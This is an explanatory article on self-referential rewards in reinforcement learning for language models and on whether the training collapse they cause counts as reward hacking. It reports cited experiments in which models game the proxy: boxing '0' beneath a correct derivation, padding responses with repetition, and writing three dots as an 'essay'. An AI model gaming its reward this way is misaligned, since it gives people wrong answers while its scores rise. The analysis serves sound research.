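# Self-referential rewards and the definition of reward hacking

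## How a model can be rewarded for its own answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces several answers to a problem, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the answers with higher rewards. The reward usually comes from a source outside the model, such as a reference solution, a set of software tests or a human rater. In the spring of 2025, several research groups began to train models using rewards computed only from the models' own outputs. One such reward gives a point to each answer that matches the model's most common answer to the same problem. A reward computed this way, with no outside check of correctness, is a self-referential reward.

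A self-referential reward scores a model against a standard that the model itself supplies. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five such rewards and found that in long training runs, accuracy rises early and later falls under nearly every setting tested, even as training keeps raising the reward. Most papers call this reward hacking, which usually means scoring well on a proxy reward (what training maximizes) in a way that fails the true reward (what the designer wants, here correctness). Whether the term fits when the model supplies its own standard depends on how these rewards work and what the training algorithm does with them.

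### Scoring against a reference answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the sampled tokens gives the probability of the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt is called a policy. A sampled answer is the final answer in one response drawn from the policy, and a second response to the same problem may end in a different answer.

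When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can extract the final answer from a model's response and compare it with the known answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), this verifiable reward, $r(y)$, is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Training tries to raise the average of $r$ over prompts and responses, which is simply the model's accuracy. The standard tool is the policy gradient:

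$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad A(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(y')].$$

Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes response $y$ more probable. The advantage $A(y)$ is the reward of $y$ minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. Responses with above-average reward therefore become more probable, and those with below-average reward become less probable. Subtracting the average (the "baseline") reduces the noise in the gradient estimate.

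Nobody knows the policy's exact average reward, so the algorithm has to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the experiments on self-referential rewards use, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and takes their mean reward as the baseline, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains. The common version also divides by the standard deviation of the group:

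$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The algorithm adds up the contributions of a batch of prompts, changes the parameters once or a few times, and samples new responses from the changed policy. Many training runs also penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model.

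### Scoring without one

A self-referential reward replaces only $r$ and leaves the rest of this procedure unchanged. The main motive is cost, since checking mathematics takes expert solutions and checking code takes test suites. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that these requirements confine training to carefully curated domains. Shafayat and colleagues also give a longer-term motive, which is that a model meant to surpass humans will have to train on problems whose solutions no human knows.

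**Majority vote.** Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, so named because they trained on the questions of the very benchmark they tested on, without the solutions. Their method samples $N$ responses, extracts the final answer $a(y_i)$ from each, and takes the most frequent answer $\hat a$ as a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct because the model itself favours it:

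$$r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}[a(y_i) = \hat a], \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a(y_j) = a].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The name is slightly inaccurate, since the most frequent answer wins even with less than half the votes. Shafayat and colleagues developed the same reward concurrently, calling it Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), and also used it on ordinary training sets with separate test problems.

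**Agreement.** Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, sort the responses in a group into clusters with the same meaning and reward each response with the size of its cluster $C(y_i)$ as a share of the group:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}.$$

With many samples, this share approaches the probability that another sample gives the same answer. A less common answer earns partial credit, whereas majority vote would give it none. The average reward over the policy is $\sum_a p(a \mid x)^2$, where $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability of final answer $a$. This sum reaches its maximum of 1 only when one answer has all the probability.

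In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) arrived at nearly the same expression by asking what majority voting optimizes. Their objective is the probability that two whole responses are identical, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2$, which rewards each response with its own probability. This is a much stricter kind of agreement, because two responses can reach the same final answer in different words. It also doesn't require voting or extracting answers, which makes it the first of the confidence rewards.

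**Confidence.** The remaining rewards read the token probabilities directly. The simplest is the average log-probability of the tokens in the response:

$$r(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The log-probability of the whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so dividing by $|y|$ gives their average. This score depends only on the tokens that the model happened to draw. Negative token-level entropy depends on the whole distribution $p_t$ over the vocabulary $V$ at each position:

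$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v).$$

Entropy is high when the probability spreads over many tokens and zero when a single token has all of it. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used negative entropy as the only reward, and so did Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Zhao and colleagues, whose method goes by the name Intuitor, chose self-certainty, a measure that earlier researchers had used to pick the best of several candidate answers:

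$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(v)\big).$$

This is the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) from a uniform distribution to the model's distribution.

Entropy and self-certainty can differ on which of two distributions is more confident. Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens. A distribution of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. A distribution of 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001 and 0.0001 has a higher entropy, 0.70, but also a higher self-certainty, 3.57. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it rises steeply as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero, even if several tokens remain likely. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also points out that a response can have a high mean self-certainty while some of its tokens score low.

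The self-referential rewards above depend only on counts of answers or on the model's probabilities. In other methods, often called "self-rewarding", the model is prompted to judge its own answer and writes a grade. That grade can be wrong about both the answer and the model's own probabilities. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches in its experiments, using confidence stated in words as one scorer and log-probability and the share of matching samples as two others. He and colleagues also exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis.

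### Why anyone expected this to work

The rewards all rest on the assumption that an answer the model gives consistently or confidently is more likely to be correct. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare the model to a student in an exam who, without outside help, reworks a problem until the answer feels certain, but they add that confidence "is not a guarantee of correctness". In support of this assumption, majority voting over a model's samples tends to be more accurate than a single sample. Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence correlates with accuracy most strongly over the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, and hardly at all over the early ones.

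In early work, Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward and raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The same model reached 63.6% when trained against reference answers, and also when trained with majority vote as the reward.

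Some of these gains have little to do with reasoning. Untrained base models often lose points by putting the answer in the wrong format, and almost any reward can train them to use the right one. Prabhudesai and colleagues controlled for this by training a second copy on a reward for correct format alone. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 11.0% and reached 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with the confidence-based entropy reward. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it scored 91.3% with the format reward and 91.1% with the entropy reward. At least for this model, the entropy reward therefore improved more than formatting on the hard problems, but it had no visible advantage over the format reward on the easy ones.

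### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose that a model answers one problem eight times, and that five of the responses end in "12" and three in "15".

| Final answer | Responses | Majority-vote reward | Agreement reward | Verifiable reward if the truth is 12 | Verifiable reward if the truth is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 5/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 1 |

The majority-vote and agreement columns stay the same whichever answer is true, because their formulas don't use the true answer. The formulas for the confidence rewards don't use it either, but they require token probabilities, which the table does not include.

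Under majority vote, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each "12" has an advantage of +0.77 and each "15" an advantage of −1.29. The agreement reward gives the same advantages after normalization, because two distinct answers produce only two reward values to rescale. If the correct answer is 12, scoring against a reference answer would also give +0.77 and −1.29, so the self-referential update is correct. If the correct answer is 15, scoring against a reference answer would give −0.77 and +1.29, so for this problem the self-referential update points in exactly the opposite direction to the correct one. The five wrong responses then receive full marks even though the scoring rule worked as written.

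In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a majority can be wrong. One is an unlucky sample. If the policy gives "12" with probability 5/8 and "15" otherwise, "15" will have the majority in about one in seven groups of eight responses, and drawing more responses makes this rarer. The other is that the policy's most probable answer is itself wrong, in which case more responses only make the wrong pseudo-label more certain. Wang and colleagues conclude that errors of the second kind generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

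A wrong pseudo-label does more damage in this example than in much of real training. The example has only two answers, so a wrong pseudo-label makes all eight rewards wrong. If the responses had instead been two "12"s and six other wrong answers, all different, those six would have correctly received zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". At the start of their run on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. This effect depends on the model giving varied answers, however, and rewarding agreement pushes it to give the same one.

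The example also treats the problem in isolation, while a real update combines many problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem at practical batch sizes. In the first batch of one training run, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but by a first-order estimate the update from the whole batch raised the expected verifiable reward on 82% of them. Errors on separate problems mostly cancelled, and the shared signal from the correctly labelled problems remained. This explains how a wrong vote can do so little harm early on, but the cancellation does not protect against errors that push in the same direction across problems.

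### A constant that changes with every update

The policy gradient above differentiates the probability of a response but treats its reward as a fixed number. This simplification is harmless for a verifiable reward, because the reference answer does not change with the parameters. *REAL* (2026), a method for training models that grade text, writes this assumption as $\nabla_\theta r = 0$ and shows that the gradient gains another term when the reward depends on the parameters. That term accounts for the change in a response's score while its wording stays the same.

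Most methods with self-referential rewards follow the convention of not differentiating the reward. Li and colleagues compute it from a frozen copy of the model, so no gradient flows through it. This makes little difference for their objective, because differentiating $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2$ in full gives twice the frozen gradient, which is a longer step in the same direction (their printed derivation omits the factor of two). Under majority vote, a small change in the parameters usually leaves the pseudo-label unchanged, so the extra term from differentiating the reward matters only near a tie. But with token-level entropy and self-certainty, a small change in the parameters directly alters the score of every response. Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty as an ordinary reward in GRPO, so their update omits this effect.

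Training changes the reward even if a single update leaves that change out of its calculation. Suppose a model gives eight answers, five of them "12" and three "15". Training on them raises the probability of "12" from 5/8 to 6/8, and the next group of eight matches these odds exactly. The agreement reward for an identical response ending in "12" rises from 0.625 to 0.75, and the group's average majority-vote reward rises by the same amount. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same loop with a popular but false answer, which is rewarded each round and gains a larger share of the vote. In our example, accuracy rises from 62.5% to 75% if the correct answer is 12, but falls from 37.5% to 25% if it is 15. A developer without the reference answer would see the same reward curve in both cases.

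## The view that collapse is reward hacking

A developer who wants correct answers but trains a model on agreement is using agreement as a proxy. This works at first because agreement and correctness are sufficiently correlated in the starting model. As training increases agreement further, past some point the gains come from answers that are consistent but wrong. Researchers who call this reward hacking argue that the policy has increased a proxy, whether agreement or confidence, while making answers less correct. In their view, it doesn't matter that the model itself supplies the votes used to measure agreement.

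In the introduction to the paper that proposed Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), Shafayat and colleagues warned that, because the reward is only a proxy, a model may learn to maximize it with increasingly consistent but possibly incorrect answers. This could weaken or even reverse the correlation between confidence and correctness on which the method depends. Their experiments produced an example of this problem.

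### Reward up, accuracy down

Shafayat and colleagues used SRT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems taken mostly from a training site for competition mathematics. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 responses to each. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside the training data and ran the same training with reference answers for comparison. At first the two runs improved at about the same rate. The SRT run peaked between steps 400 and 600, at roughly double the base model's accuracy and three quarters of the comparison run's final accuracy. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the comparison run continued to improve slowly.

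As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped. So did the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the base model, which measures how far the token probabilities have moved since the start. The researchers read outputs from after the collapse and found essentially random tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem. These responses scored very well, so the optimizer had worked.

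Shafayat and colleagues also explain why one should expect this. Majority vote rewards consistency regardless of correctness, so a policy that gives the same response to every input earns the maximum reward. A policy that solves every problem earns the same maximum, so the reward alone doesn't explain why training would favor the constant response. They add that the constant response may be easier to reach than real solutions, which is plausible for problems as hard as DAPO's. Performance also collapsed on the easier MATH training set, but only after more than two passes through the data.

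A collapse seen in one model with one set of training choices could be the result of bad tuning. He and colleagues tested this possibility more thoroughly than anyone else. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller general-purpose model, on the same DAPO problems, once with majority vote and once with reference answers. Early on, training with majority vote worked as well as training with reference answers, or better. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell, as did the share of rewards that agreed with what a reference answer would have given. He and colleagues call this "obvious reward hacking".

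For each of five rewards, they then varied the sampling temperature, the number of problems per parameter change, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the number of responses per problem. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly all led to one eventually. Even a long run that combined all the stabilizing choices collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They suggest that the pattern may be a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. But the tuning runs all used one small model, so they are better evidence about training settings than about other models.

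In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained more models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on 1,024 problems in mathematics or science, using either majority vote or self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. With majority vote, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward increased. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, which improved under majority vote in both subjects and kept its gains in mathematics to the end of the run. Those gains might not have survived a longer run, but the result shows that a rising majority-vote reward can accompany lasting improvement.

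A stronger starting model also softens the decline without preventing it. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with majority vote for ten passes through 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 76.31% to a peak of 79.77%, then fell to 75.09%, slightly below where it started.

### How each formula fails

If training exploits the reward, the form of the failure should depend on the reward's formula. He and colleagues found that it does, with five rewards leading to three kinds of failure. They compared majority vote, self-certainty, token-level entropy, average log-probability (which they call trajectory-level entropy) and the probability of the whole response, tuning the settings for each. They tracked accuracy, response length and the entropy of the model's token probabilities.

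The overly short outputs came from rewarding the probability of the whole response, which falls with nearly every added token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of about 0.35, while a 200-token response has a probability of less than one in a billion. A model can therefore gain far more reward by shortening its reasoning than by improving it. In the experiment, the responses became more confident and too brief.

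**Repetition.** Token-level entropy and average log-probability both divide by the number of tokens, which removes the penalty on length. But the average improves whenever the model adds tokens that are easier to predict than the rest, such as a phrase it has already repeated several times. If a 200-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 800 repeated tokens with a log-probability of −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.11 without changing the solution. He and colleagues saw the model pad its responses with repeated text under both rewards.

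These two failures are closely linked. He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probability would probably reduce the bias toward short outputs. But that average is the same formula they list for trajectory-level entropy, which failed because it led to repetitive outputs. The change would remove one way to score well without solving the problem, but it would introduce another.

**Gradual decline.** Majority vote and self-certainty held up best, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. He and colleagues attribute this to majority vote depending only on the final answer, so padding or cutting the text doesn't directly raise the reward. They consider self-certainty less aggressive than maximizing probability because it compares the model's distribution with a uniform one at each position.

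That explanation does not make self-certainty safe. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so very predictable padding should raise it. Rahman and colleagues used the same formula and saw it collapse everywhere, after only about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. In longer training, Ye and colleagues saw a self-certainty run end in overconfident repetition, although they describe their version as rewarding the likelihood of the whole response, which is a different quantity. The slow decline that He and colleagues observed may therefore reflect the length and settings of their runs more than the formula.

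Ye and colleagues also tried a confidence reward on open-ended writing tasks, which have no single correct answer to vote on. They asked the model to put its reasoning in one field and its finished text in another, and rewarded low entropy in the second. The model was soon filling the second field with three dots for nearly every task. The dots earned a high reward because they are extremely predictable, but they are useless as writing.

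These cases are hard to describe as honest mistakes that training made worse. The starting model surely did not give high probability to three dots as a good essay, or to endless repetition as a good proof, yet anyone can easily work out from the formulas in advance why such outputs score well. Proponents of the reward-hacking view count this among the best evidence that training has found weaknesses in the proxy.

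### Correct working, wrong answer

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) objected to rewards based only on final answers, because a model could earn reward under majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. They proposed a reward that also scores the intermediate steps.

Rahman and colleagues later printed two responses that fit this description almost exactly, both from step 846 of Qwen2.5-3B's majority-vote training on science. One problem asks how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculates that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then boxes "0" as its final answer. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque $\tau_0$ and a resisting torque proportional to its speed, with constant $k$. The model derives the right expression, $\tau_0/k$, and again boxes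 "0". Both responses received the full reward of 1 because all the other responses in their groups had also boxed "0".

Ye and colleagues measured the same kind of collapse over a whole run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority vote on the 7,500 mathematics problems, taking eight responses to each. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the mean reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. By the last 50 steps, almost every answer was "1". About 2.4% of the reference answers are also "1", so the collapsed model's accuracy was the same as that of always answering "1".

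The reward apparently has a ceiling of 2, because Ye and colleagues add a point to the vote score when the answer is properly boxed. Part of the early rise may therefore reflect better formatting. But the mean could reach 1.996 only if the formatting and vote scores were both close to their maximum.

In the printed example from this run, the task is to add the two values of $x$ at which a fraction's denominator, $3x^2 + 5x + 2$, equals zero. The model finds $-\tfrac{2}{3}$ and $-1$, adds them to get $-\tfrac{5}{3}$, and then gives 1 as its answer.

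Ye and colleagues describe a feedback loop to explain runs in which nearly every answer is the same. Random errors in the pseudo-labels can't explain such runs. In the loop, an answer that happens to be common, such as "1", wins some votes, and the update makes it more probable. Because the same parameters produce the answers to all problems, "1" also becomes slightly more probable on problems where it had few votes, and wins more votes there in the next round. Once every response in every group is "1", all the advantages are zero and the vote gives the model no signal to leave that state.

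They also measured where the model had changed. The KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply on the tokens of the final answer and much more slowly on the tokens of the working. This fits the incentives, because the vote depends only on the final answer and the penalty for drifting adds up over tokens, so the model can reach agreement with little penalty by changing one or two answer tokens. Ye and colleagues used this finding to develop a remedy that excludes the answer tokens from the update. In the run that Shafayat and colleagues examined, the working had also degenerated into random tokens. Majority vote doesn't score the working, so it gave the model no direct reason to preserve it.

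The evidence is less clear on how often correct working preceded a wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues print two cases and Ye and colleagues one, and neither group counts them across a collapsed run. Ye and colleagues did have an evaluator rate responses to the 2025 AIME problems, and it found that the working supported the final answer in only half of the majority-vote model's responses. A wrong answer usually doesn't show whether the model could have done better, but in the printed cases the model wrote the right answer a line or two before the one that earned the reward.

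### When the majority is simply wrong

Same-answer collapse is an extreme outcome, and descriptions of reward hacking often cover much more. Shafayat and colleagues summarize reward hacking as favouring outputs that are confidently incorrect, and He and colleagues warn of it wherever confidence does not match correctness. Read literally, these descriptions include a popular wrong answer to a single problem, even if the output looks normal and the model answers other problems differently.

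In the earlier example, a model answers one problem eight times, with five responses ending in "12" and three in "15". Majority vote pushes the model toward "12" in the same way whichever answer is correct. On the broad reading, this process is reward hacking if the correct answer is 15 and successful learning if it is 12. The broad reading sorts cases by their outcome, so an observer with a complete record of the training but no answer key could not apply it.

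A second difficulty is that, under the broad reading, a training run can improve accuracy and still count as reward hacking on many problems. Suppose a model faces 100 problems, each with two possible answers. It answers correctly with probability 0.7 on 60 of them and 0.3 on the other 40, so its accuracy is 54%. Suppose training then drives every problem to its initial majority answer. He and colleagues prove this kind of convergence under the assumption that the majority never changes. The model ends up always right on 60 problems and always wrong on 40. Its accuracy has risen to 60%, but under the broad reading those 40 problems are all cases of reward hacking.

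Wrong majorities of this kind can limit how far a model improves, but they can't by themselves take it from 44.0% to 2.4%. A drop that large requires the model to also abandon correct answers it used to prefer. The broad reading therefore includes harmless and even beneficial runs, and it leaves out the loss of correct answers that makes other runs harmful.

An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In a set of 2,048 training problems, they replaced some of the reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer to that problem, and kept these labels fixed throughout training. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains on test problems even when 70% of the labels were wrong in this way. Llama models did worse from about 50%. Evidently, a model can improve overall while being rewarded for its own most frequent mistakes on most problems,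 at least for some models and when the remaining 30% of labels are correct. The comparison isn't exact, since a model's most frequent wrong answer need not be its most frequent answer overall.

### Judging the whole policy

People who hold this view have a good reply, which is that the term shouldn't be applied to single problems. Judged one update at a time, no proxy would count as hackable. Suppose human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and training makes a model's answers longer. The same update adds useful detail on some questions and padding on others, but the raters' preference for length can still be hacked. To tell whether it was, the developer checks whether scores went up while answers got worse over all the questions that matter.

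On this view, whether a self-referential reward was hacked depends on how the policy's mean reward and mean accuracy changed between the start and end of training. In Ye and colleagues' run, mean reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while mean accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. This counts as reward hacking even though some of the updates along the way were also the right ones. The verdict requires an answer key, but the developer's goal was correctness all along, and one can't judge whether a policy serves a goal without measuring it.

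The reply also fits how developers deal with the problem. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks. This is ordinary advice for a proxy that works for a while and then fails. A developer who watched only the reward would have kept the collapsed model, which had the highest reward of the run.

Accepting the reply means giving up the broad reading, or at least treating a wrong majority on one problem as a risk of hacking rather than an instance of it. It also means that whether a run counts as reward hacking depends on when it is measured. By the two averages, the SRT run on DAPO was learning until about step 500 and reward hacking some time later, although the algorithm followed the same rule at every step. The 14-billion-parameter model of Ye and colleagues would count as a success at its peak of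 79.77% and as a case of reward hacking at 75.09%, because it was then 1.2 points below its starting accuracy. The term would then cover both this slight loss and a model that answers "1" to everything.

Someone who holds this view can accept these consequences, since on this reading the term describes a result (the proxy went up and the goal went down) and not its cause. A wrong answer that was already the model's most likely answer before training and a "0" boxed beneath a correct derivation can both contribute to the same fall in accuracy, but they seem to need different explanations.

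## The view that collapse is only sharpening

On the rival reading, collapse is only what researchers call sharpening, in which each update moves probability toward the outputs that the policy already favours. Accuracy falls wherever the favoured output is wrong. Suppose a model answers "12" to a problem five times out of eight before training and eight times out of eight afterwards. If the correct answer is 15, its accuracy on that problem has dropped to zero because it has become more consistent in a mistake it was already making. On this reading, "hacking" is the wrong word because the policy hasn't learned to exploit a flaw in the reward.

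Nobody in this literature seems to have defended that conclusion outright, so it has to be reconstructed from the theory of sharpening. The researchers who developed the theory do not draw it. He et al., who prove the theorem that the view relies on most, describe their own results as reward hacking. Zhang et al., in their paper on scoring intermediate steps, prove that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, and state in the same proposition that reward hacking follows if that answer is wrong. Both groups treat sharpening as the mechanism that produces reward hacking. Anyone who wants to call the collapse sharpening instead of reward hacking has to show why knowing the mechanism should change what we call the result.

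### Sharpening toward a frozen model

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain why training a model on its own outputs could help, even though it can't create information that the model lacks. They argue that a model may be better at recognizing a good response than at producing one. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is intractable in the worst case. Training can do some of that search in advance, so that a single sample from the trained model is as good as the best of many samples from the original.

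They define sharpening as any process that tilts a base model toward responses with a higher self-reward, where the self-reward comes from the base model and stays frozen. The simplest choice is the log-probability of the whole response, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. If training also penalizes drift from the base model with strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

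With $\beta = 1$, this squares each probability and rescales. Two responses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.69 and 0.31. Their order stays the same for any $\beta$, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the more likely response approaches 1.

Huang and colleagues first tested the idea without training anything. They drew up to 50 responses per problem and kept the one with the highest probability under the base model. Across six tasks and seven models, this always beat taking a single random sample. In some cases, though, accuracy fell as they drew more samples. This happened either because the base model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide, or because the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on grade-school problems.

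The second failure is relevant because He and colleagues saw the same bias toward brevity when they trained a model to maximize the probability of its whole response. The model in Huang and colleagues' experiment had not been trained on that reward, but it already gave short responses the highest probability. This fits the sharpening view, although a critic can answer that whole-response probability was a poor measure of quality from the start.

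### Majority vote, round by round

With majority vote the self-reward isn't frozen, because every round takes a new vote. He and colleagues handle this by analysing one round at a time. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy at the start of round $k$ and $r_k$ the majority-vote reward computed from its samples. Holding the vote fixed for the round, they consider the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$:

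$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_k(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

The solution is a standard result:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_k(y)\, e^{r_k(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

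The majority-vote reward is always 1 or 0, so the exponential takes only two values. Responses that end in the majority answer have their probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, all others by 1, and then $Z$ rescales everything. If the majority answer had total probability $p$, its new probability is

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. In the table, the majority share starts at 0.6, $\beta = 1$ gives a factor of 2.718, and every round reaches its optimum.

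| Round | Share before | Odds before | Odds after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.50 | 4.08 | 0.803 |
| 2 | 0.803 | 4.08 | 11.08 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 11.08 | 30.13 | 0.968 |

If the majority answer is correct, accuracy on this problem rises from 60% to 96.8% in three rounds. If the problem has only two candidate answers and the minority answer is correct, accuracy falls from 40% to 3.2%.

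After $k$ rounds the odds have grown by a factor of $e^{k/\beta}$, the same as after a single round with a penalty $k$ times weaker. The penalty slows sharpening but doesn't stop it, because it applies to drift from the latest policy rather than the original one. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same accumulation in diffusion models trained on a fixed reward. Without an anchor to the initial model, repeated updates concentrate on whatever scores highest. In Huang and colleagues' frozen version, sharpening has a stopping point for any $\beta$ above zero, so their two responses settled at 0.69 and 0.31.

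A real update does not reach the optimum of its round, so He and colleagues assume that it covers some fraction of the distance. If that fraction were one half, the shares in the table would be 0.70, 0.78 and 0.85, and they would still approach 1. By the theorem, the policy converges to giving the initial majority answer every time. All responses that end in the majority answer gain by the same factor, so their relative probabilities never change. In the limit, the model should still reason toward that answer in the same variety of ways as the starting model.

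The $\beta$ in the theorem is partly fictional, because the default training runs of He and colleagues had no penalty for drift. With $\beta$ at zero, a single completed round would take the majority share to 1. The theorem is therefore best read as a model of the direction of training, not its exact rate.

### The two assumptions

The proof assumes that the majority answer to each problem stays the same from the first round to the last. He and colleagues argue that it will, because with enough samples the vote picks the policy's most probable answer, and training then raises that answer's probability. The argument holds if nothing else changes the probabilities for that problem. But in ordinary training, updates on thousands of other problems change the same parameters, and in long runs on large training sets the assumption fails.

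The other assumption is that every update makes progress. The main text states this as a majority share that rises in every round, which is too weak because the share could rise by smaller and smaller amounts and level off at 0.8. The appendix proof uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. The theorem's geometric rate, in which the remaining error shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, requires updates that cover the whole distance.

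Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average update on a single problem without any idealized optimum. For two possible answers and groups of three samples, the average change in the log-odds of an answer with probability $p$ is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so the more common answer always gains on average. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is correct. Near certainty, the change in $p$ shrinks with the square of the remaining distance to certainty, so there is no fixed fraction of that distance that every update closes. The stronger condition therefore fails late in training. The more common answer's share still approaches 1, but more slowly than the theorem states.

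He et al. checked their assumptions by training on four MATH500 problems separately, for 50 steps each, with 1,024 responses per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share ended between 98.5% and 99.8%. This is good evidence for the theorem when training on a single problem.

The starting shares in that check were between 6.6% and 15.1%. In one case, an answer that the model had given about one time in fifteen ended up in 99% of its responses. The model "already preferred" this answer only in the sense that no other answer was more common. This is a bigger change than making an existing opinion firmer, which is how defenders of the sharpening view often seem to describe the effect of training.

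Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, reach a similar result without assuming a stable majority. They study the agreement reward on one problem with $n$ possible answers and add exploration as a pull toward the uniform distribution. They prove that if this pull is weaker than $1/n$, the policy commits to the answer that was most probable at the start, for almost any starting distribution.

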